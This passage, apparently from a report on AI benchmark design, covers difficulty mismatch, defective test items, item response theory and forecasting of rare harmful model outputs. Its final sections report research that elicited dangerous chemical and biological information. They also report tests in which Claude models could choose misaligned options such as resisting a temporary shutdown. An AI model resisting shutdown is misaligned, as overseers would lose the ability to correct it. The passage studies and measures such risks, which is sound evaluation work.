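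Humanity's Last Exam reports how many attempts contributors made to write questions that the models would fail, and about 19% of them succeeded. That is not a failure rate in real use, because the contributors were experts who could win money by defeating the models. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices.

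Screening questions against one generation of models can also hide failures in the next. GPT-5, a 2025 model that was not used in the screening, had the highest score in the 2026 article, at 25.3%. It therefore correctly answered some questions that the earlier models got wrong, although its developers could have seen the public questions before releasing it. GPT-5 might also get some questions wrong that the earlier models answered correctly. The screening removed any such questions, so the benchmark cannot reveal those failures.

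### Adversarial benchmarks and the original problem

Benchmarks built from difficult or misleading cases are often called adversarial. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) argues that such a benchmark no longer represents the original problem well, so even a high score may not mean good performance on that problem.

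In one example, a neural network was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of everyday things. Its accuracy was 77% on the original mix of images and 69% on a mix with more hard ones. Such an average combines two effects, because hard images lower the score but training on more of them may make the network better at them. In some experiments, the network also got worse at easy images, especially when few were left in the training data. This counts against the dominance argument, which rests on the assumption that a system able to handle hard cases can handle easy ones.

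Evaluators can sometimes estimate a system's average result in real use from a benchmark if they report its results at each level of difficulty. A system's average result is the sum, over all levels *h*, of *p*(*h*) × *R*(*h*), where *p*(*h*) is the share of cases at that level and *R*(*h*) is the system's average result on them. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and a chatbot fails on 2% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its failure rate on the benchmark is 31%. If only 1% of real questions are hard, its failure rate in use is about 2.6%.

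This correction works only if the hard items are a random sample of the hard cases in the original problem. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues built their test sets from the hardest images in a reserved part of the same collection. Humanity's Last Exam has no such collection to draw from, because contributors wrote its questions to defeat certain models. Those questions may differ from others of equal difficulty, and knowing how often users ask hard questions would not be enough to correct the score.

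A defender of adversarial benchmarks can reply that they are meant to find weaknesses and distinguish between strong models, not to estimate failure rates. As models improve, easy items stop being useful for this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which scores no longer reliably separate the best models, and rated it high or very high in 29. Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, although differences in age make the comparison uncertain.

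This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the benchmark is a small-scale version of real use. It also doesn't make the hardest item especially valuable. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*'s model of benchmark quality, an item separates systems best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the strongest ones. An item that every system fails cannot help rank them, though it can reveal a weakness they share if the answer key is right.

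### Benchmarks as weights along a difficulty scale

Sun and colleagues use a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A model's benchmark score is the average of its success rates at the items' difficulties, with every item weighted equally. If two models do equally well on easy items but differ on hard ones, a benchmark with mostly easy items will give them similar scores.

Sun and colleagues' first measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the weights must move to match a target distribution. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have difficulty 0.2 and half have difficulty 0.4, while the cases that matter to the evaluator are split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Half the weight is already in place and the other half must move by 0.4, so the distance is 0.2.

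A theorem connects this distance to errors in comparing two models:

|*D*(benchmark) − *D*(target)| ≤ *L* × *W*

Here *D* is one model's lead over the other in average score, *W* is the Wasserstein distance, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the lead can change along the difficulty scale. Suppose the stronger model has no lead at difficulty 0.2, a lead of 10 percentage points at 0.4 and 30 points at 0.8. Its lead grows by 5 points for each 0.1 of difficulty across this range, so *L* is 0.5. The model leads by 5 points on the benchmark and by 15 on the target, so the error is 10 points. With *W* at 0.2, this is the maximum possible under the theorem (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10).

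If one model leads the other on the target by more than *L* × *W*, the benchmark must rank them correctly. The same inequality applies to one model's average score if *L* is the fastest rate at which its success changes with difficulty. In both cases, the inequality limits the error in averages but doesn't limit the worst case.

#### Gaps between neighbouring items

Sun and colleagues' other measure is the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items. They show that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than this gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement completely, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. A wider range must contain at least one item, so enough repetition will reveal the improvement.

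The proof also applies to a model that gets worse. A software update could therefore cause many new failures at difficulties between those of two items without changing the model's result on any item.

### Results for 25 benchmarks

To estimate difficulty, Sun and colleagues ran 12 language models of widely varying ability on 21 benchmarks and took up to 32 answers per item. For four benchmarks of longer tasks, they used published results from other models. Then they compared the spread of item difficulty in each benchmark with an even spread from 0 to 1.

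The mismatch was at least 0.10 in 10 of the 25 benchmarks. For scale, a benchmark with every item at the midpoint would have a mismatch of 0.25. The largest gap was at least 0.10 in eight benchmarks. The table shows six examples.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science questions | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
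| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 | School mathematics competition | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| SWE-bench-Mini | Fixing software problems | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

A large benchmark can still have a poor mix of difficulty. Of the 25 benchmarks, ScienceQA has the most items and the largest mismatch. CORE-Bench Hard has the smallest mismatch, but its 45 items leave a wide gap. The mismatch figures are fairly stable, with a typical uncertainty of about 0.01. The figures for the largest gap are less stable because each depends on the positions of only two items.

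The mismatch figure measures only size, so MedQA's 0.157 could come from too many easy questions or too many hard ones. An evaluator would need to see the full distribution to know which.

### An even spread is not real use

An even spread of difficulty is a default target that isn't based on measurements of what users ask. Sun and colleagues justify it for evaluators who don't know which difficulties matter. Suppose an evaluator knows only that one model leads another by 10 points on average across the scale. The lead could be concentrated anywhere, so uneven weights might understate it. Only even weights guarantee that the measured lead will be the full 10 points. Sun and colleagues do not claim that an even spread is best when evaluators know more.

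A benchmark can match real use and still do badly by this standard. Suppose users' questions are most common at difficulty 0 and become steadily rarer until there are none at difficulty 1. A benchmark with this mix would be perfect for estimating average performance in use, but its distance from an even spread would be one sixth (about 0.167), the second-largest mismatch among the 25.

The scale also cannot show whether real use contains anything harder than the benchmark. Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark separately, so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest is at 1. The hardest item would be at 1 for both a primary-school quiz and a research-level exam, and neither could have a gap above it. One extremely hard item would also push the others together near the bottom of the scale and leave a gap below it.

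A single scale can also hide a missing kind of case. The medical company could remove every question about children from its benchmark, and the remaining questions might still be spread evenly from easy to hard. Both measures would look good, although the benchmark would not test how the chatbot answers parents. Sun and colleagues' method for closing gaps would probably not solve this problem, because it uses a language model to rewrite existing items at the missing levels of difficulty, and rewriting questions about adults is unlikely to produce questions about children. The method did narrow gaps in difficulty on eight benchmarks, where adding three new items to each benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by about a third on average.

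Statistical models with several kinds of difficulty might do better, but when Sun and colleagues tried two and three kinds on their smaller benchmarks, most of the estimates were unstable. Their results still show that a single difficulty scale is only an approximation. They took pairs of items and checked how often an AI model did worse on the one that was easier for the models overall. This happened in 26% of comparisons on MedQA, and in 6% to 29% across the 25 benchmarks. Some reversals are due to chance, since each model answered each MedQA question only four times, but the dominance argument requires that there be no real reversals.

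Sun and colleagues can show that a benchmark's mix of difficulty differs from a target, but not which failures users will meet as a result. They came closest to testing the consequences when they removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the spread of difficulty more even. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. Agreement improved for five benchmarks and did not change for three, and the average correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93. The largest rise was for Minerva-Math, from 0.60 to 0.79. But this test compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks, and finding out what failures a mismatch conceals would require results from the same system in real use.

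## Whether the hardest items are really hard

The worst result in a benchmark may come from an item that is truly hard for the system, a defective item, or bad luck. An item is defective if a wrong answer key, an unclear question or a faulty grader makes a correct response count as a failure or an incorrect one count as a success. Audits have found many defects among the items that systems fail most often.

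### Programming tasks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI picked from SWE-bench in 2024. To filter out faulty problems, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

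OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions that made the problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

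Most of the faults come from the way SWE-bench marks answers. Each problem is based on a bug that programmers reported and later fixed. The model gets the report and the unfixed code but not the tests, and its fix must pass every test. But programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that is just as good can fail.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one problem involves changing pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original programmers added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the problem description never mentions it. A model can fix the fault completely and still fail, because the tests crash when they can't find the function.

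In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One set of tests covered three faults, although the description mentioned only one. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, while the best system was failing 19%. The two sets differed, because models had passed some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so they had seen those problems in training.

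Memorization is a problem for the dominance argument, which treats success on a very hard item as evidence that a system can handle easier ones. A system that passes because it remembers the answer may not be able to fix even an easy new fault in a company's own software.

#### Tests that pass incomplete work

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were confirmed as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

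Some tests in SWE-bench Pro check too little, which hides failures because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. So between 30 and 69 tasks could pass work that a user would find unfinished. An evaluator who looks only at the items with the worst results would miss these tasks.

### Image questions that defeated every model

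Defects are also common among hard items outside programming. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that ask questions about images, and tested 12 models from five companies on them. Human reviewers confirmed defects in 27.8% (about 193) of the 695 items that no model answered correctly.

The defects were of three kinds:

- an incorrect answer key;
- an ambiguous question, or one without enough information to answer it;
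- a grader that could not recognise a correct answer in another form, such as a synonym, a rounded number or an equivalent formula.

The other 502 items may be truly hard, so an item that every model fails is not necessarily defective. But an evaluator who picked one of the 695 at random would have more than a one in four chance of choosing a defective one. Neither this study nor OpenAI's audits examined the hardest item in each benchmark, which could be more or less likely to be defective.

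Defects are much rarer in benchmarks as a whole. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 3.3% of the labels in ten major benchmarks were wrong. An example shows why the share is so much larger among the hardest items. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have the wrong answer key, and that systems always fail those 20. A weak system that also fails 180 sound items has 200 failures, 10% of them due to defects. A stronger system that fails only 20 sound items has 40 failures, half of them due to defects. As systems improve, a failure on the same benchmark becomes less likely to reveal a real weakness.

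### Finding bad items from patterns of answers

Experts cannot carefully check every item in a large benchmark, but they can use systems' results to choose which ones to check. Strong systems should usually do better than weak ones on a sound item. If the weak systems do better, the answer key may be wrong.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. Researchers commonly summarise a system by its average score. If that score contains all the information about the system's ability, success on one item should never make success on another less likely. The test therefore averages each item's correlations with all the other items and flags the items with the lowest averages for expert review. Experts reviewed 50 flagged items from each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84%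 of the flagged items were flawed.

One flawed item came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The automatic grader accepted "$7" as the total price of some ice cream but rejected "$7.00". Another came from AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The item asked for a demeaning story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better results, so a bad result could just mean that the model had understood the question.

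*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, it compared a curve in which models become more likely to match the answer key as their ability rises with one in which they become less likely. A hard but sound item fits the rising curve, because the strongest models start to get it right. An item with a wrong answer key usually fits the falling curve. After reading other models' arguments, an AI model judged that 95% of the 200 items that most strongly fitted the falling curve were mislabelled. That figure is less certain than one from a full human review.

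These methods do not work well for an item that every system fails, because identical results cannot correlate with anything and there is no curve to fit. Land and Bikel removed items on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer, and examined the unanimous failures separately. An evaluator who wants to know whether such an item is really hard needs someone to check it.

Some valid items also look defective. Land and Bikel's method flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that they assumed were correctly labelled. On these six, weaker models seem to have guessed almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on the same plausible wrong answer. If the answer keys are right, stronger models do worse on these questions, and an evaluator needs to know that. Deleting every item with an unusual pattern would remove such questions and make the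 remaining items fit one shared order of difficulty better, whether or not real cases fit one.

### Bad luck in the worst result

Even a benchmark with no defects can exaggerate how badly a system does on its worst item. The medical chatbot gave no dangerous answers to most of the 1,000 questions, but 4 of its 100 answers to the worst one were dangerous. Suppose the chatbot in fact answers every question dangerously 1 time in 200. With 100 answers per question, about 606 questions would get no dangerous answers, and there is a two in three chance that the worst would get exactly four.

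So chance alone could produce the manager's results. The company would report a failure score of 4% for a question whose true score is 0.5%. If it asked that question another 100 times, it would probably get no dangerous answers. The reported score is too high because the company used the same answers to choose the worst question and to score it, so the chance failures that helped get the question chosen also raised its score.

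Reynolds recommends splitting the trials. The company could choose the worst question using 50 of the answers and estimate its failure score from the other 50. Bad luck in the first half would not carry over to the second. But the chosen question might not have the highest true failure score, so this method may understate how bad the benchmark's worst item is.

Selection noise makes the worst tested item look worse than it is. A small benchmark also misses rare cases, which makes the worst case in real use look milder than it is. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Collecting more answers per item reduces the noise, but covering the missing cases requires more items or a different way of choosing them.

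#### How the hardest items change

Repeated tests of the same 100 mathematics questions show that which questions seem hardest can depend on when models are tested and how many attempts they get. In the first stage of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 41 questions were not solved by any model. In the second, three models tried each question 20 times, and 20 questions remained unsolved. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, although only 15% of its attempts were correct. With a single attempt per question, many of those 44 would have seemed too hard for it.

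By September 2026, there were only four questions that no newer model had solved. Most of the newer models had tried each question once. Models had solved three of those four in earlier stages. The newer models may have been unlucky or may have been worse at those questions, but one attempt is too few to tell.

#### Two measures of the worst items

Evaluators also need to define "the worst items." Reynolds shows why with a simulation in which the true failure rates are known. A simulated system answers the same items under normal and altered conditions. It does very badly on a tenth of them, but equally badly in both conditions, with an expected loss of .80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

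One estimate measures how much the system's performance drops when conditions change, on the tenth of items where it drops most. It is .0013, and the true value is zero. The other measures the expected loss on the riskiest tenth of items. It is .7911, and the true value is .80.

Both estimates are accurate, but a company that published only the .0013 could suggest that its system had no serious weakness. The number shows only that the weakness did not get worse. Reynolds does not claim that real evaluations often produce such a large difference, and both measures cover a tenth of the items, not the single hardest one.

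### What item response theory assumes

Even if an item is sound and its result is not a fluke, the dominance argument still needs a shared order of difficulty. Item response theory estimates such an order from a table of systems' results. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, explain that a system has high ability if it tends to solve the difficult items, and that an item is difficult if only the most able systems solve it. Each definition depends on the other, so a computer estimates abilities and difficulties together, adjusting both until they fit the table as closely as possible.

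The two-parameter item response model gives the probability that a system of ability θ correctly answers an item of difficulty *b* as 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))). A larger *a* means that the item separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

Here are the results for two invented items:

| System | Item A: difficulty 1, *a* = 2 | Item B: difficulty 0, *a* = 0.5 |
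|---|---|---|
| Strong (ability 3) | 98% | 82% |
| Weak (ability 0) | 12% | 50% |

Item A is harder under the model because its *b* is higher. Yet the strong system almost always solves item A and fails item B 18% of the time. An evaluator who assumed from its result on item A that it would do at least as well on item B would be wrong, even though both items fit the model perfectly.

The two-parameter version still puts systems in a single order, since a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item (*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026). Real results do not always follow this order. *JE-IRT* (2025) examined 112 language models on ten benchmarks and found that stronger models routinely missed items that weaker ones solved. Some of these reversals could be luck or defects, but the paper takes them as a sign that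 models specialise in different subjects. It therefore replaces the single order with a statistical model in which ability depends on the kind of question.

### Failures on easy items

Evidence that language models fail easy questions spans several generations of models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models and found that questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But even as developers made the models larger and trained them to follow instructions, there was still no range of easy questions on which the models never failed.

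Defective items could explain some apparent failures on easy questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this by cleaning 15 older benchmarks, or random parts of them. They gave the questions to several leading models and manually inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Then they corrected wrong answer keys and deleted badly written questions. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks because a perfect score should be possible.

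Cleaning the benchmarks removed many of the failures. Defects had caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen and regretted doing so "because it got full of ink". Most of the models gave the wrong answer when asked whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee.

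Weaknesses varied by model. On the cleaned high-school mathematics questions, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 21 errors and OpenAI's o1 made two at its medium setting. On the pronoun questions, Claude made three errors and o1 made eight. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes calculated correctly that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second.

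These models are now old, but newer ones also fail tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the connected shapes or separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite its strong results on reasoning and programming. Three people averaged 96.1%. With only 85 puzzles and three people, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between people and models is far too large to be chance.

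As with the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9, the dominance argument could hold despite these results only if the models' own performance defines difficulty. But the models mostly solved different puzzles from one another, which would be unexpected if they all shared one order of difficulty.

#### People and models find different items hard

A question that no person can answer may be easy for a model. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts got wrong. Some of the hardest puzzles for people were therefore not the hardest for the model, and its success on them would be little help in predicting where it might fail.

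Subject matter can also affect accuracy more than difficulty does. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French trivia at three levels. The models' average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. But on the six topics that were hardest for the models, their accuracy stayed close to random guessing at every level. Five French speakers did better on those topics, and their scores fell gradually as the questions got harder. A model that can answer expert questions on one topic may therefore fail beginner questions on another.

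The order of difficulty can even change when the questions are translated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of MMLU with the English original and found that difficulty changed significantly for 21% of the items in Spanish and 27% in Japanese. Poor translations may explain some of these changes, but a company that finds the hardest item in English cannot assume that it is also the hardest in Japanese.

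### Evidence for a partly shared order

Difficulty is partly shared across systems. *Zipbench* (2026) examined 20 language models on four benchmarks and found that one order of difficulty was consistent with the results of all 20. Each model's success rate tended to fall as the items got harder. But the study measured success rates over groups of neighbouring items, so a few surprising failures within a group would hardly affect the result.

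Land and Bikel also found that item response theory makes useful predictions. They hid 10% of the models' results, fitted an item response model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. It predicted them better than each item's average success rate did, so knowing a system's general ability helps predict its results on individual items.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may dominate language models' results because they all begin by learning to predict text from the internet. Similar training could also explain why models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*.

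Models with similar training can still fail different questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models a set of common-sense questions and compared which ones each model failed. A one-parameter statistical model ranked the systems in much the same order as their overall scores. But which questions a system failed also depended partly on how its developers had trained it, and different training methods produced different blind spots, not just smaller ones.

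A partly shared order is enough to predict that a strong system will usually do well on easy items. The dominance argument requires more, because its conclusion is that no case in real use will be worse than the hardest item, and a single easy question that the system gets dangerously wrong is enough to refute that.

### Why hard items can still rank systems

Hard items are still useful for comparing systems, especially without the defective ones. Yuan and colleagues cut their 23,250 items to 7,262 by removing defective items, items that nearly every model solved, and items that models could answer without seeing the image. They ranked 27 models on both sets, and the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. By their measure, the smaller set also separated the models 78% more clearly.

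Cleaning a benchmark can greatly change how systems rank when their scores are similar. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models compared on GSM8K before researchers revised the benchmark, and the second-highest afterwards.

But a ranking does not show how often any of the systems fails. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the models' average score fell by 20.3% on the smaller set, while their order hardly changed. Two chatbots that fail on 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of their users' questions would rank in the same order as two that fail on 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. A company may need only the ranking to choose between two chatbots, but it needs the failure rates to decide whether either is safe enough to release.

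## Forecasting failures rarer than any in the test set

The manager of the medical chatbot looked only at the worst question's failure score and ignored the scores just below it, which help show how much worse the worst case would be in a larger sample.

Jones and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. They call it the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution from extreme value theory, the mathematics of how the largest value in a sample behaves as the sample grows.

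### How the method works

The forecaster has a test set of *m* queries, drawn at random from the deployment distribution, and wants to know how bad the worst of a much larger number, *n*, will be. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, *p*. The forecaster can take many answers to the query and count the bad ones. If the unwanted answer is a fixed piece of text, the forecaster can instead calculate the model's exact probability of producing it.
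2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest counts as a case that 1 query in *m* + 1 reaches, the second-highest as one that 2 in *m* + 1 reach, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, through these ten points, where *S* is the share of queries that reach the score ψ.
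5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. The forecast score is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

The conversion in the second step is needed because a rising line through the probabilities themselves would eventually forecast a failure rate above 100%. The scores have no upper limit, so a line through them can keep rising while the probability only gets closer to 100%.

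Suppose that 1% of test queries have a score of at least −1.5, which is a probability of about 1.1%, and that 0.1% have a score of at least −1.0, or about 6.6%. The score rises by 0.5 each time the cases become ten times rarer. Extending that line gives these figures:

| How rare the query is | Score | Probability of a bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | test |
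| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | 55% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.0 | 87% | forecast |

An evaluator who looked only at the worst of 1,000 tested queries would report about 6.6%. If the linear trend continues, the figure for the worst of 100,000 queries is more than five times as high.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose chance of a bad answer exceeds some threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the behavior frequency. In the example, the line predicts that about 1 query in 540,000 has at least a 50% chance of a bad answer. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when each of *n* queries is answered once. This can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad answer, at least one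 bad answer is almost certain.

### Forecasts of harmful answers

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, a language model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers calculated the probability that a model would respond with a specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

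The forecasts were based on 100 to 1,000 requests and checked against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The log-normal method used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of only the top ten.

Errors are given in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The average error in forecasting the worst request was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal method, or factors of about 50 and 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecasts 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a system look safer than it is.

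The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the forecasts differed from the true probabilities by less than two percentage points on average. But an error of a factor of 1,000 matters to an evaluator who needs to know whether a failure will happen once in a million answers or once in a billion.

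Larger tests gave better forecasts. The table shows the Gumbel-tail method's average error in powers of ten.

| Test requests | 10,000 held-out requests | 50,000 held-out requests | 90,000 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

The fall in the last column does not mean that longer forecasts are easier, because that column is based on far fewer forecasts. With 100,000 requests per subject, the researchers could make at most nine separate comparisons with 10,000 held-out requests, but only one with 90,000. In the paper's highlighted example, which uses 900 test requests to forecast failures in 90,000 others, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

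The method did better at forecasting how many requests would exceed a threshold. The researchers measured the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, and made forecasts only for thresholds exceeded so rarely that the test was unlikely to include such a request. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude (a factor of about six) for the Gumbel-tail method and 4.04 (a factor of about 11,000) for the log-normal method. The log-normal method also got worse as the test grew, probably because more typical requests provide little information about extreme ones.

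### Forecasting compared with reading off the worst item

One experiment compares the forecast directly with the manager's approach of using the worst test result as the forecast. Jones and colleagues took repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 10,000. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while the manager's approach was off by a factor of about three.

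The difference was larger in the cases that matter most, where no test request had a failure rate above 50% but some held-out request did. In these cases, the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.4, while the worst test result was off by a factor of more than five. The forecast correctly predicted a failure rate above 50% for the worst held-out request in three-quarters of them.

Counting bad answers also lets chance distort the forecast, as it can distort the worst result in a benchmark. Suppose again that the medical chatbot answers every question dangerously 1 time in 200, so that no question is worse than the others. In a test of 1,000 questions with 100 answers each, chance might produce four dangerous answers to the worst-scoring question and three to each of the next nine. A line through those ten scores would put the worst of a million questions at about 10%, which is 20 times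 too high. Exact probabilities avoid this problem, but they are available only when the forecaster can specify the unwanted text in advance. A forecaster who relies on sampled answers should use most of the extra samples on the worst-looking questions, because only the top ten scores affect the line.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Then they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. The Gumbel-tail forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by about 15% on average, and the log-normal forecasts by about 30%. When no test prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the errors grew to factors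 of about 1.5 and 1.9, respectively.

The more accurate method lost its advantage when the researchers scored each system prompt on ten questions together. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

### Why the scores might follow a line

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the logarithm of the share of cases above a score to fall in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a growing sample follows one of three kinds of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, applies to tails that fall off roughly exponentially, which produce such a line.

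The theory does not show that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues motivate the choice by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of compute rises. They reason that searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for relying on it comes from the experiments.

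Ten scores are too few to test whether the line is the right shape. Statisticians describe a tail by an index that is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. The Pareto tail with exponent 2 has an index of 0.5. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses the standard formula for the error in estimating this index. For ten scores and a true index of zero, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.3. Ten scores therefore cannot reliably distinguish an exponential tail from that Pareto tail, although the two lead to very different forecasts.

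Even 100 scores can be too few to estimate the tail reliably. Zhou measured the toxicity of a model's replies to 2,000 prompts and estimated the tail from the top 5%, or 100 scores. Adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. The fit in the smaller study had passed a standard test, so passing such a test is weak evidence that the estimated shape is right.

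Zhou also found that the choice of scale affects how heavy the tails look. On the original 0-to-1 toxicity scale, the tails of four models looked very heavy. When Zhou converted the ratings to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the indices fell to between −0.18 and zero, so the tails were close to exponential or a little lighter. This gives some support for using a straight line after a suitable conversion, but Zhou used a different conversion from Jones and colleagues and studied the ratings of single replies rather than the chance of a bad one.

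### Why the forecasts usually run high

The Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate risk even when the scores do follow a line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,001 case, but its real rarity depends on luck. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the top score is about 1.8 times as rare as the method assumes, while the tenth-highest is about 1.05 times as rare. The top points therefore tend to sit too high for their assumed rarity, which makes the fitted line too steep.

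The fitting method adds to the error. Jones and colleagues predict rarity from score, then solve the equation for score. When the points don't lie exactly on a line, this makes score rise more steeply with rarity than predicting score from rarity directly would.

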